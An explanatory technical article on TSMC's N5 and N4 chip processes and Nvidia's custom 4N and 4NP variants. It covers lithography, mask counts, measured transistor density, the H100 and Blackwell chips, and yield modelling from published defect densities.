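# TSMC's N5 and N4 chip processes and Nvidia's custom 4N and 4NP versions

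## The 5nm-class processes and how they are printed

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips. It began volume production with its 5nm-class processes, the N5 family, in 2020 and has since used them to make processors for phones, personal computers and data centres. Nvidia, the American designer of graphics and AI processors, has its own custom versions, 4N and 4NP. Most of the AI accelerators installed in data centres between 2023 and 2025 were made with processes from this family.

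TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips from its customers' designs. Intel and Samsung both design and make chips, but TSMC does "production and nothing else", according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* (2020). The factory builds many copies of a chip at once on a wafer, a disc of pure silicon 300 mm across, and then saws them apart. It builds each chip upward in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and a stack of metal wiring above them. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, washes away the part the light has changed, and etches or fills the exposed areas. A plate called a mask carries the pattern for each exposure. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, which limits a single chip to 858 square millimetres.

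A transistor is a switch: voltage on its gate lets current through a channel or blocks it. In a FinFET, the type that the whole N5 family uses, the channel is a thin upright fin of semiconductor and the gate wraps over its top and sides, which gives better control than a gate lying flat on the surface. Chip designers rarely draw transistors one by one. They assemble circuits from standard cells, small prebuilt blocks such as an inverter or an adder, which sit in rows like bricks. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains the two dimensions that matter: the height of the cell, and the contacted gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, which sets its width. ("Pitch" always means the repeat distance, a line plus the gap beside it.)

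A process node is the complete recipe for all this. Node names once corresponded to a real length on the chip, but "5nm" does not. WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process* describes it as a commercial name for a generation. Nothing in N5 repeats at close to 5 nm. According to later measurements, its gates are about 51 nm apart and its tightest wires 28 nm apart.

### Six versions of one process

TSMC has kept refining N5 even after 3nm-class processes arrived. The table lists the standard versions with TSMC's advertised gains. The speed and power figures are usually alternatives, so a designer can take the extra speed at the same power, the power saving at the same speed, or some of each.

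| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Speed | Power | Area, density or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | N7 (7nm) | 15% faster | 30% lower | 1.84 times the logic density |
| N5P | 2021 | N5 | 5% faster | 10% lower | No gain stated |
| N4 | 2022 | N5 | Higher, no figure | Lower, no figure | 6% smaller area |
| N4P | 2023 | N5 | 11% faster | 22% better efficiency | 6% denser |
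| N4X | 2024 | N4P | 6% faster | More leakage | No gain stated |
| N4C | Risk production, first half of 2025 | N4P | No gain stated | No gain stated | Up to 8.5% lower cost per die |

*Optimized for Mobile and AI*, TSMC's current overview of its processes, is the source for the N4P and N4X speeds and the dates for the N4 versions. It lists N4C as being in risk production, which is early manufacturing for customers who accept that the process is still being adjusted. TSMC (2024) had scheduled N4C for volume production in 2025, but its annual report for 2025 recorded only that customers had submitted finished designs.

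Several of these numbers have changed. For N5P, WikiChip gives earlier figures of 7% more speed or 15% less power, while the table uses TechRadar's 5% and 10%. TSMC's 2020 annual report compared N5P with N7 instead, claiming about 20% more speed or about 40% less power. Multiplying N5's gains over N7 by N5P's gains over N5 gives 21% and 37% with the lower pair and 23% and 40% with the higher one, so the annual report's figures don't show which pair is right.

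N4's area gain is also uncertain. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Extends Its 5nm Family With A New Enhanced-Performance N4P Node* puts the shrink at 6% and attributes it to redesigned cells and changed layout rules. In *TSMC Preps Cheaper 4nm N4C Process For 2025*, Shilov (2024) quotes Kevin Zhang, a TSMC vice president, describing a 4% density improvement from "optical shrink". Perhaps the optical shrink alone gives 4% and the new cells supply the rest, but Zhang did not say so. N4's speed gain can be calculated from TSMC's (2021) N4P announcement, which claimed that N4P was 11% faster than N5 and 6% faster than N4, so N4 must be about 5% faster than N5.

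N4X is for processors that run hot and fast. When TSMC (2021) introduced it, the company promised up to 15% more speed than N5 and up to 4% more than N4P at 1.2 volts. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Details N4X Process for HPC*, reported that the later figure of 6% over N4P compares the fastest-switching transistor type in each process, on the critical paths that limit a chip's clock speed, with N4X's transistors running above their normal voltage. A whole processor moved from N4P to N4X would not necessarily run 6% faster.

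The processes in this family have compatible design rules, the long list of minimum widths, spacings and overlaps that a layout must obey before the factory will accept it. A large chip contains hundreds of blocks drawn to those rules, many of them licensed from other firms, and the customer has paid to simulate and test every one. Moving to a process with different rules means redrawing and retesting them. If the new process is compatible with the old rules, the customer can keep most of that work and still get the extra speed.

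TSMC had already done this with N7 and its successor N6. According to its overview, some customers resubmitted the same layout and got a chip of the same size, with better yield from a simpler process. Others rebuilt the design with denser cells, which also made the chip smaller. TSMC describes N4, N4P, N4X and N4C as compatible with N5 in the same way. Shilov was more cautious about N4C in 2024, noting that some design rules had changed and saying it was unclear whether blocks made for N5 could be reused.

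### What TSMC disclosed in 2019

TSMC presented the original N5 process in December 2019 at the International Electron Devices Meeting in San Francisco. According to the abstract, on the *Logic* page of TSMC's research arm, N5 has about 1.84 times the logic density of N7 and either runs 15% faster or uses 30% less power.

The 1.84 figure applies to logic only. Memory cells shrank by a factor of about 1.35, and analog circuits by 1.2 or 1.3, depending on the source. TSMC gave the example of a phone processor that is 60% logic, 30% memory and 10% analog, and expected such a chip to shrink by 35–40%. Applying these factors gives about 63% of the old area, or an overall density gain of roughly 1.6, which is consistent with that estimate. Later measurements of the logic cells showed a gain of only about 1.5.

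SRAM is the memory that holds working data next to the logic, and it often fills a large part of a processor. An N5 SRAM cell stores one bit in 0.021 square micrometres, which was the smallest published at the time. A faster variant takes 0.025 square micrometres.

The main change to the transistor was a "high-mobility channel", a fin made of a material that carries charge more easily than plain silicon. *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform Featuring EUV* (Draper, 2020) reported that it increased drive current by about 18%. TSMC would not name the material. Chips pair two kinds of transistor, one that conducts with electrons and one with "holes", the gaps electrons leave behind. Geoffrey Yeap, who presented the paper, told the audience that only one kind had the new channel but declined to say which. Dick James, a contributing editor at Semiconductor Digest, argued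 that it was the hole-conducting transistor and that the material was silicon-germanium, since pure germanium fits so badly on a silicon crystal that it would create defects. Scotten Jones, who models the costs of chip processes and wrote up the talk for SemiWiki, thought the same.

TSMC also offered up to seven threshold voltages (the voltage at which a transistor turns on). Low-threshold transistors switch fast but leak current even when off, so a phone chip uses them sparingly, while a server chip can use more of them. The fastest type reached a peak speed 25% above N7's. Cells with three fins per transistor added another 10% but were less dense, so they suit data-centre processors better than phones.

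The paper didn't give the gate pitch, fin pitch or metal pitch, so readers couldn't tell how big the transistors were, and most of its graphs used relative units. Jones was "very disappointed", and pointed out that Intel and GlobalFoundries had given real dimensions for their processes at the same conference in 2017. Session chairs told him that they had debated whether to accept the paper and had rejected another company's for the same omission. James made the same complaint and assumed that withholding the dimensions was company policy. Outsiders had to estimate the transistor density themselves. Jones guessed at the pitches and got 185 million transistors per square millimetre. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, multiplied a known N7 figure by 1.84 and got 177 million.

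### Why lines this fine need extreme ultraviolet light

The smallest pattern that a projection system can print in one exposure follows a simple relation:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the repeat distance, so lines at a 28 nm pitch have a half-pitch of 14 nm. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of illumination and the quality of the light-sensitive film, and engineers try to make it as small as possible. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, because at least two beams of light must pass through the optics to form an image of the lines. Fine lines on a mask split light into separate beams, which spread wider as the lines get finer. The finest image forms when two beams pass through opposite edges of the optics. The stripes they produce where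 they meet then have a half-pitch of one quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture.

Immersion lithography, the older method, uses 193 nm light and puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Printing a 28 nm pitch this way would require a k1 of 14 × 1.35 / 193, or about 0.10, which no improvement in lenses or film can achieve. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, so the same calculation gives a k1 of 0.34, which is demanding but possible.

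EUV light complicates the scanner because glass and air both absorb it. The scanner therefore works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror, and after eleven reflections only about 2% of the light reaches the wafer.

Without EUV, a factory has to build a dense layer in several steps, a method called multi-patterning. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, puts the practical limit of one immersion exposure at a pitch of 80 nm. Two interleaved exposures reach about 50 nm rather than 40, because the second never lines up perfectly with the first. Self-aligned double patterning avoids that error. The factory prints temporary ridges, grows a thin coating on both sides of each, and removes the ridges, which leaves two lines where there was one. Each round halves the pitch, from 80 nm to 40 and then to 20, so a 28 nm pitch needs two rounds. The result is a set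 of unbroken parallel lines, which further masks must cut into useful pieces. *Impact of EUV patterning scenario on different design styles* (2016) warned that wiring near a 30 nm pitch would take more than four immersion exposures per critical layer, with severe effects on cost and yield.

It is less certain than most accounts suggest that TSMC prints N5's tightest wires in one EUV exposure. *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5* (McLellan, 2020) describes the EUV layers as single patterning, and WikiChip lists EUV on N5 as single exposure. But *Application-Specific Lithography* (Chen, 2023) cites research suggesting that even lines running in one direction could need two exposures at a 28 nm pitch. Lines running in both directions at that pitch would need two, because each direction needs its own illumination.

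Only the fins and the lowest metal layer have a 28 nm pitch, so the doubt about single exposure applies to little of the chip. WikiChip reports that the fins are quadruple-patterned, which suits them because they start as a plain grating. Single exposure is more likely for the lowest metal layer, but TSMC has not published the recipe. The second metal layer has a pitch of 35 nm, which gives a comfortable k1 of 0.43.

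### Counting the masks

TSMC said that N5 used EUV on more than ten layers. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, which builds the EUV scanners, also said "over 10" in remarks quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. All the more precise figures come from outsiders. Shilov (2019), in *TSMC's 5nm EUV Making Progress*, reported that the process could use EUV on up to 14 layers, compared with four on N7+, TSMC's first EUV process. That maximum is consistent with WikiChip's estimate of 11 to 13 layers but slightly below Jones's estimate of about 15.

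Estimates of the total number of masks differ more:

| Source | EUV masks in N5 | All masks in N5 | All masks in N7 | N5 without EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on SemiWiki | About 15 | 70 | 78 | Not given |
| McLellan | More than 10 | About 75 | Not given | More than 100 |
| Cutress | More than 10 | 75–80 | 90–95 | More than 110 |
| WikiChip | 11–13 | About 81 | About 87 | About 115 |

TechRadar also printed 81, without a source. The figures differ mostly because they assume different mask counts for TSMC's 16nm process. TSMC's 2019 paper graphed mask totals only relative to that process, with 16nm at 1.00, N7 at about 1.44 and N5 at about 1.30. Assuming 54 masks at 16nm gives 70 for N5, and assuming 60 gives 78. The graph does show that N5 needs about 10% fewer masks than N7, the first time that TSMC's total had fallen from one generation to the next.

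TSMC has given three figures for how many immersion steps one EUV step replaces: more than four in the text of its 2019 paper, more than three in Yeap's talk, and five in an illustration. McLellan sensibly explains that the number depends on the layer, since some layers would have needed triple patterning and others quadruple. James took the illustration to show a routing layer in which one exposure replaced several patterning steps and a couple of cutting masks. WikiChip's figures imply a ratio of nearly four to one. It reports that 11 to 13 EUV masks replace about 35 immersion layers, but the 35 must be the net saving after the EUV masks are added, because its totals fall from 115 to 81.

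Fewer steps mean less time in the factory and fewer chances to add a defect. EUV scanners are slower than immersion machines, processing about 175 wafers an hour against 300 by Cutress's figures, but one EUV pass still takes less time than four or five immersion passes.

The same arithmetic explains why N4 uses more EUV layers but fewer masks than N5. N5 still prints some layers with several immersion steps. If TSMC replaces the four masks for one such layer with a single EUV mask, the EUV count rises by one and the total falls by three. Y.J. Mii, then TSMC's head of research and development, gave this reduction in masks as the purpose of N4's extra EUV layers, according to Tech Design Forum's *TSMC fills in sub-nodes as EUV gains ground*. N4P and N4C each cut the total again. TSMC's announcements don't quantify any of these reductions, so any estimate of N4's mask count has to start from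 the disputed count for N5.

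## Measured density and Nvidia's 4N and 4NP

An outside estimate of 171 million transistors per square millimetre for N5's logic density, based on TSMC's claimed gain over N7, circulated for years. Angstronomics measured standard cells in Apple's A15 phone processor and found that the actual figure is about 138 million.

### From cell dimensions to logic density

The calculation uses a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel promoted. It combines two common standard cells: a NAND gate, which is a simple logic gate with four transistors, and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and has about 32. The NAND gate counts for 60% and the flip-flop for 40%:

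logic density = 0.6 × (4 / NAND cell area) + 0.4 × (32 / flip-flop cell area)

A NAND cell is three gate pitches wide and a flip-flop about 19. Angstronomics measured a cell height of 210 nm and a gate pitch of 51 nm from electron-microscope images by the teardown firm System Plus Consulting. The NAND cell covers 3 × 51 × 210 square nanometres, or 0.0321 square micrometres, and the flip-flop covers 0.2035 square micrometres. Dividing each cell's transistor count by its area gives 124.5 million transistors per square millimetre for the NAND cell and 157.3 million for the flip-flop. The weighted average is 137.6 million.

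An error of 1 nm in the gate pitch would change the result by about 2%, and real flip-flops vary in width and transistor count. But the same method gives 100.3 million for Intel's 10nm process, close to Intel's own figure of 100.8 million. To reach 171 million, N5 would need cells 180 nm tall and a gate pitch of 48 nm. Those dimensions are too far from the measurements for the difference to come from an error in reading the images.

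N7's dense cells are 240 nm tall with a gate pitch of 57 nm. They also need an extra gate pitch to separate them from their neighbours, so the two cells are effectively 4 and 20 pitches wide. That gives N7 a density of 90.6 million transistors per square millimetre, and makes N5 1.52 times as dense rather than 1.84. N5's smaller cell height and gate pitch account for a factor of 1.28, and the narrower separation between its cells accounts for a factor of 1.19.

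N5 gained least in cell height. The pitch of the tightest wires shrank by 30%, from 40 nm to 28 nm, but the cells became only 12.5% shorter. This is partly because N5 fits five signal wires across a cell where N7 fits four. The rest of the difference comes from how N5 separates neighbouring cells. N7 places two dummy gates between them, while N5 uses one and ties it to the power rail. This saves width and leaves the fins unbroken, which keeps the mechanical strain that speeds up the transistors more even. But the connection to the rail takes up vertical space, so the cells must be taller.

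### Why TSMC's figure was higher

TSMC based its density claim on a whole processor core, the Arm Cortex-A72, rather than on this formula. Design software can lay out the same core in a small, slow version or a larger, faster one, so each process has a curve of area against speed. TSMC can choose which point on N5's curve to compare with which point on N7's. Angstronomics accepts that testing a real core is in some ways more realistic, because it includes both wiring and transistors, but objects that finished processors match the formula much better than they match TSMC's claim.

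*TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) was harsher, saying that TSMC "lied". That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The 1.84 figure may well be true of the core and speeds TSMC picked, but it was a poor guide to the chips customers would get.

Apple's A14, the first N5 chip announced, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres, a chip density of 134 million per square millimetre. Phone processors had usually come close to the calculated logic density of their process. The A14 reaches 97% of the measured 137.6 million but only 78% of 171 million.

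Before anyone had published measurements of the cells, SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* (2020) attributed the shortfall to memory, which shrank much less than logic. In TSMC's example of a phone processor, the chip would be about 1.6 times as dense as before if logic shrank by a factor of 1.84, but only about 1.43 times if logic shrank by a factor of 1.52. SemiAnalysis put the A14's actual gain at 1.49, which is between the two and so didn't show whether memory alone was responsible. The measured cells later showed that memory limited the chip's density, but logic also fell well short of the claimed 1.84.

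### Faster cells and N4

The cells described so far have two fins per transistor. N5's faster three-fin cells are taller and wider. Patel and Ahmad of the research firm SemiAnalysis published the N4 dimensions as an exclusive, so the evidence for them is the firm's reporting, not published images. Putting these dimensions into the same formula gives the N4 densities below.

| Process and cell | Cell height | Gate pitch | Logic density (million per sq mm) |
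|---|---|---|---|
| N7, dense | 240 nm | 57 nm | 90.6 |
| N5, dense | 210 nm | 51 nm | 137.6 |
| N4, dense | 206 nm | 49 nm | 146 |
| N5, high-performance | 280 nm | 57 nm | 92.3 |
| N4, high-performance | 274 nm | 55 nm | 98 |

Both types of N4 cell are about 6% denser than their N5 equivalents. The dimensions may also explain why TSMC has given both 4% and 6% for N4's shrink. A uniform 2% optical shrink would reduce the cell height from 210 nm to 206 nm and the gate pitch from 51 nm to 50 nm, making the area 4% smaller. Reducing the gate pitch by one more nanometre would account for the other 2%. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the published figures are in whole nanometres.

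### What Nvidia has said about its versions

The H100 is the main AI processor of Nvidia's Hopper generation. In its white paper on the chip, Nvidia described the process as "TSMC's 4N process customized for NVIDIA" and reported that the chip has 80 billion transistors and an area of 814 square millimetres. Nvidia said 4N allowed a faster clock, better performance per watt and more processing units than the previous-generation A100, which used TSMC's N7.

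Nvidia gave slightly more detail about Ada, a generation of graphics chips that also uses 4N. According to Nvidia's white paper on Ada, its engineers worked closely with TSMC to optimise the process for GPUs and used high-speed transistors in the critical paths that would otherwise limit the clock speed. Nvidia says Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, uses a "custom-built TSMC 4NP process". Nvidia doesn't name the standard process that it and TSMC started from in any of these descriptions.

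Nvidia had used custom processes before 4N and 4NP. One earlier generation used a TSMC 12nm process called FFN, for "FinFET NVIDIA", and another used a custom Samsung process called 8N. Nvidia also uses 4N and 4NP for chips other than GPUs. It confirmed in 2022 that its Grace server processor uses 4N, as 3DTested's *Nvidia Details Grace Hopper CPU Superchip Design* reported. Its switch chip for connecting Blackwell GPUs uses 4NP.

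This kind of work is usually called design-technology co-optimisation. The foundry and the customer adjust the recipe and the circuits together, whereas normally the foundry fixes its recipe and the customer designs to it. For example, if a few slow paths limit a GPU's clock speed, the foundry can develop a faster transistor that leaks more current, and the designers can use it only on those paths. This speeds up the chip without wasting much power.

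Nvidia has not listed its changes, but N4X, TSMC's own high-performance version, shows the kinds that are possible. Shilov reported that TSMC refined the transistors for speed and drive current and added denser capacitors to steady the power supply. Patel and Ahmad add that TSMC lowered the resistance of the wiring, and that the capacitors raised performance by a further 2–3%. A large customer could plausibly ask for any of these changes, its own standard cells, or exceptions to particular design rules. One such exception is a narrower margin between logic and memory, which Angstronomics mentions as a way to raise density without shrinking transistors.

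A change to the basic pitches is much less likely. Angstronomics notes that variants of a process rarely alter its critical dimensions, apart from slightly relaxing the gate pitch. New pitches would also force Nvidia to redraw the blocks it licenses from other firms.

### Which process is 4N based on?

Nvidia's closest thing to an answer is in slides by Bill Dally, its chief scientist. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists the processes behind a decade of Nvidia chips as 28nm, 16nm, 7nm and 5nm, with the H100 as the latest chip. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the Blackwell-generation B200 to the chart and "4nm" to the list. This suggests that people at Nvidia think of 4N as a 5nm process and 4NP as a 4nm one. But such labels are loose, and a slide about performance is weak evidence about process engineering.

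Nobody has published measurements that would settle it. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and sells reports on them, analysed the structure of 4N in a report on Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card and that of 4NP in *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025). The public summaries of these reports only call the processes Nvidia custom versions and give no dimensions. Yole Group's teardown report *Technology, Process and Cost* labels the H100's process N4, but its public description gives no measurement to support the label.

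Leaks and press reports disagree about which TSMC processes 4N and 4NP are based on. TechSpot (2024) relayed a claim by kopite7kimi, a well-known leaker of Nvidia's plans, that 4N derives from TSMC's 5nm process, not its 4nm process. HWCooling's *Blackwell* likewise describes 4N as a modified N5, and 4NP as a further tuning of 4N. 3DTested treats 4N as a variant of N4. The Next Platform says Hopper uses a custom N4 and Blackwell a modified N4P.

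The TechSpot article mixes up the process names. It attributes 6% more density and 22% better efficiency than N5 to "4NP", but those are TSMC's figures for the standard N4P. It also lists Blackwell's AI chip as made on 4N, while Nvidia says the chip uses 4NP.

N5 is slightly better supported than N4 as the parent of 4N, since Dally's labels and the leak both point to N5. A published measurement might not settle the question. A gate pitch of 49 nm would point to N4, but 51 nm could mean either process, because customers can move an N5 layout to N4 without redrawing it. Patel and Ahmad report that MediaTek did this with its Dimensity 9000 phone chip. The two processes differ in density by only about 6%.

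### Chip density from the A100 to Blackwell

Nvidia's published figures allow a direct comparison of finished chips. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a talk by two Nvidia engineers (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), also gives the areas of the A100, H100 and AI Blackwell. AD102 is the largest Ada graphics chip, and GB202 is the largest Blackwell graphics chip.

| Chip | Process | Transistors | Area (sq mm) | Million per sq mm |
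|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7 | 54.2 billion | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 4N | 80 billion | 814 | 98 |
| AD102 | 4N | 76.3 billion | 608.5 | 125 |
| GB202 | 4N | 92.2 billion | 750 | 123 |
| Blackwell AI processor (two dies) | 4NP | 208 billion | More than 1,600 | 121–130 |

The H100 is 1.50 times as dense as the A100, which is further evidence for the measured ratio of 1.52 rather than TSMC's advertised 1.84.

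The Blackwell range is calculated from two limits, because no measured die area has been published. Each die has 104 billion transistors and must fit within the 858 square millimetres that one exposure can print, so its density is at least 121 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia says the two dies together cover more than 1,600 square millimetres, so the density is below 130 million. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* describes the dies only as "near-reticle sized". The public summary of TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) assigns all 208 billion transistors to one die, which must be a mistake, because it would imply a density of at least 242 million.

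Blackwell is therefore 23–32% denser than the H100, much more than the 6% that separates N4P from N5. Design choices probably explain most of the gap, since AD102 is 28% denser than the H100 on the same 4N process.

It is harder to say which choices mattered. The H100's density matches that of the high-performance cells, but this is weak evidence that Nvidia filled the chip with them, because AD102 is denser even though it runs at 2.52 GHz, well above the roughly 1.85 GHz inferred from the H100's white paper. Differences in cache memory also explain little. AD102 has 96 MB of level-2 cache, which the whole chip shares, and the full H100 die has 60 MB. Patel and Ahmad's figures for N5 memory work out at about 200 million transistors per square millimetre. If both caches have that density, the rest of the chip has about 122 million per square millimetre in AD102 and 96 million in the H100,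 so the gap hardly changes without them. The H100 devotes more area to memory interfaces and links to other GPUs, which are less dense than logic, but Blackwell has similar circuits and is dense anyway.

### Blackwell's two dies

Blackwell uses 4NP, though Moyer wrote in *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* that the market had expected a 3nm process. According to SemiAnalysis, this was the first time Nvidia had not moved its data-centre GPUs to a new node. The V100, A100 and H100 had all been about as large as one exposure allows, and each had gained transistors from a denser process. Without a denser process for Blackwell, Nvidia had to use more silicon to add transistors.

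Nvidia put two dies in one package and joined them along one edge with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, so that software treats them as a single GPU. Tirumala and Wong explained that Nvidia still made each die as large as possible because moving data within a die is faster and takes less energy than moving it between dies.

Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 because it has two dies instead of one, each with 1.3 times as many transistors. Moyer put the gain in peak AI performance at 2.5 times, which is only about 25% more per die. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists the power as 1,000 watts, up from 700 for the H100.

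### How much of the speed came from the process

The step from the A100 to the H100 is a better test of the process, because the two chips are almost the same size. Nvidia's preliminary figures give the H100 about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, against 312 trillion for the A100. That is a gain of 3.2 times, and Nvidia divided it into three parts:

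- Each processing unit does twice as much work per clock cycle.
- The H100 has 132 active units and the A100 has 108, or 1.22 times as many.
- The clock is about 1.3 times faster.

The process seems at first to have contributed only to the clock speed. TSMC promised 15% more speed from N5 at the same power, so about half of the increase in clock speed must have come from elsewhere, such as Nvidia's tuning, the circuit design or extra power. The H100 has about 3.2 times the throughput of the A100, but it can draw 700 watts rather than 400, so its throughput per watt is about 1.8 times as high. Nvidia also sells a 350-watt H100 with fewer active units and slower memory. Nvidia's figures for ten applications put its performance at 65% of the 700-watt version's, so the larger version uses up to twice the power for about 1.5 times the performance.

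But the process also made the other two gains possible by fitting nearly 1.5 times as many transistors into a slightly smaller area. Nvidia used some of the extra transistors to add units and the rest to enlarge each unit, which got twice as many ordinary arithmetic cores and a third more local memory. The doubling of work per clock came from Nvidia's design, but that design would have been much harder to fit on an N7 chip of the same size.

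The same difficulty affects the best-known estimate of how much process technology has helped Nvidia. In a 2023 talk, Dally calculated that a single Nvidia chip could run AI models 1,000 times as fast as one from about ten years earlier. He attributed the gain to four factors that multiply to exactly 1,000: 16 from simpler number formats, 12.5 from instructions that do more work at once, 2 from skipping zeros in the model and only 2.5 from the move from 28nm to 5nm. Merritt's account of the talk for Nvidia, *Heeding Huang's Law*, presents this as proof that progress no longer depends on shrinking transistors.

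Dally's factor of 2.5 is best read as a minimum. From Volta (the V100's generation) to Hopper alone, the number of transistors on a chip of about 815 square millimetres rose from 21 billion to 80 billion, a factor of 3.8. Dally's factor is smaller, so it can't include everything the extra transistors made possible. For example, the complex instructions run on tensor cores, which take up space on the chip.

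In 2024, Dally raised the total to 5,000-fold with the B200. He doubled the factor for number formats to 32, added a factor of 2 for the second die and raised the process factor from 2.5 to 3. By his count, the change from 4N to 4NP made Nvidia's chips about 1.2 times faster.

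## Yield, capacity and the early customers

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that meet their specification, and on a new process it depends heavily on die size. A stray particle usually ruins only the die it lands on, so the same density of defects spoils a much larger share of large dies than of small ones.

### From defects to yield

The simplest yield model, the Poisson model, assumes that defects land independently and at random. If a die has an area of A square centimetres and the wafer averages D defects per square centimetre, the die has AD defects on average and a chance of e^(−AD) of having none. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, reports that this model proved far too pessimistic for large dies. Defects tend to cluster, and ten defects that could ruin ten dies if spread over the wafer ruin only one if they land on the same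 die.

In 1964 Murphy allowed for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place, between zero and twice its average, with values near the average the most likely. Averaging e^(−AD) over that range gives Murphy's formula:

Y = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

In its 2019 paper on N5, TSMC reported an average yield of about 80% for a test chip, and more than 90% on the best wafers, but did not give the chip's area. Cutress calculated the area from the chip's SRAM. The chip had 256 million bits of SRAM at 0.021 square micrometres each, for a total of 5.376 square millimetres, and TSMC said that SRAM took up 30% of the chip. That makes the chip 17.92 square millimetres, and an 80% yield at that size implies 1.27 defects per square centimetre.

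The defect density estimate could easily be too high because it counts only the area of the memory cells. Memory also needs supporting circuits, which Patel and Ahmad put at 30% of a memory block. Including them raises the chip's area to about 27 square millimetres and lowers the defect density to about 0.85. The paper was also ambiguous about which of two test chips the yield described. Cutress had first applied the yield to a memory-only chip and got a defect density of 4.26.

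The table applies Murphy's formula to a phone chip the size of Apple's A14 and a GPU the size of the H100. The two lower defect densities are illustrative values for a more mature process.

| Defects per sq cm | Phone chip (88 sq mm) | GPU (814 sq mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 36% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 92% | 47% |
| 0.06 | 95% | 63% |

A wafer holds about 63 dies the size of the H100, by a standard approximation. At 1.27 defects per square centimetre, TSMC would have got less than one working GPU per wafer. The exact figure is uncertain because yield models disagree most when a die has many defects. The Poisson model gives one working GPU in 31,000, while a model for severe defect clustering, which EESemi's *Test Yield Models* calls exponential, gives 9%. The exponential model gives 47% for the phone chip, whose yield is far higher than the GPU's whichever model is right.

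A phone maker can accept a yield of a third because it sells enough chips to absorb the cost of moving to a new process early. Cutress thought his figure of 32% for a 100 square millimetre chip would satisfy some early adopters. David Schor of WikiChip told him it was a little low for that stage of development. But the test chip lacked the self-repair circuits that commercial chips often have.

### How quickly N5's defects fell

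TSMC gave much better figures in August 2020, a few months after volume production began. In *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, Cutress (2020) read 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre from TSMC's graph, and TSMC expected to go below 0.10 in the next quarter. N7 had taken three quarters of volume production to reach 0.09. The true improvement may have been smaller than the twelvefold drop from 1.27 in eight months suggests, because the earlier number was inferred from one test chip and the later one comes from TSMC's own tracking.

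TSMC (2021) repeated that N5's defect density was improving faster than N7's had, probably partly because EUV reduced the number of steps. TSMC had also developed its own pellicle, a thin film that keeps particles off the mask, where they would print the same flaw in every exposure. Frumusanu (2021), in *TSMC Manufacturing Update*, thought the pellicle must have helped N5's yield, but TSMC gave no technical details.

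Later TSMC processes have not clearly improved on N5's defect density. Shilov (2024) reported TSMC's claim that N3E, its second 3nm process, had about the same defect density as N5 at the same age. In 2025 TSMC compared the defect densities of four generations, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Defect density fell most steeply early on for N5 and N4, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. The article is inconsistent about N2, the 2nm process. It puts N2's defect density below N5's at the same stage, but then describes N2's curve as starting higher. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* describes N2's and N5's defect densities as equal.

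TSMC said in 2025 that high volume and a wide variety of products both help it remove defects faster. Apple was nearly the only N5 customer in 2020, so the process had little product variety, and volume probably helped more than variety in its first year.

The published defect densities for the mature process come from outside TSMC. *100x Defect Tolerance*, by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips and competes with Nvidia, says TSMC's 5nm process "reportedly" has about 0.1 defects per square centimetre. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses the same value, which may come from Cerebras. In *TSM Defect Density Trend and Projection for 5nm*, SemiWiki forum user hskuo read a value of about 0.06 for late 2021 from TSMC's 2020 graph, but that was a projection. A figure of 0.1 is a reasonable working assumption, though perhaps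 a little pessimistic given TSMC's lower projection in 2020.

Yield therefore explains why a large GPU could not have been the first N5 product, but it only partly explains why the H100 came two years after the A14. By August 2020, Murphy's formula already predicts a yield of about 45% for a GPU of that size. AMD's processors also suggest that something else delayed customers. They use small dies, which are about as easy to make as a phone chip, yet the first ones on N5 also arrived in autumn 2022.

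Design schedules probably explain some of the delay. A company that wanted to sell a large GPU in 2020 would have had to choose its process years earlier, before anyone knew how fast N5's defect rate would fall. Nvidia chose N7 for the A100, which it launched that year. N5 capacity was also scarce, and Apple took most of it.

### Selling chips with defects

Nvidia can use dies that have some defects, so a yield of 47% doesn't mean that it throws away more than half of them. The H100's die has 144 compute units, 60 MB of level-2 cache and 12 memory controllers. Nvidia (2022) lists 132 of the units, 50 MB of the cache and 10 of the controllers as active in the main version. The 350-watt version uses only 114 units, and one of the die's eight clusters of units can be completely inactive.

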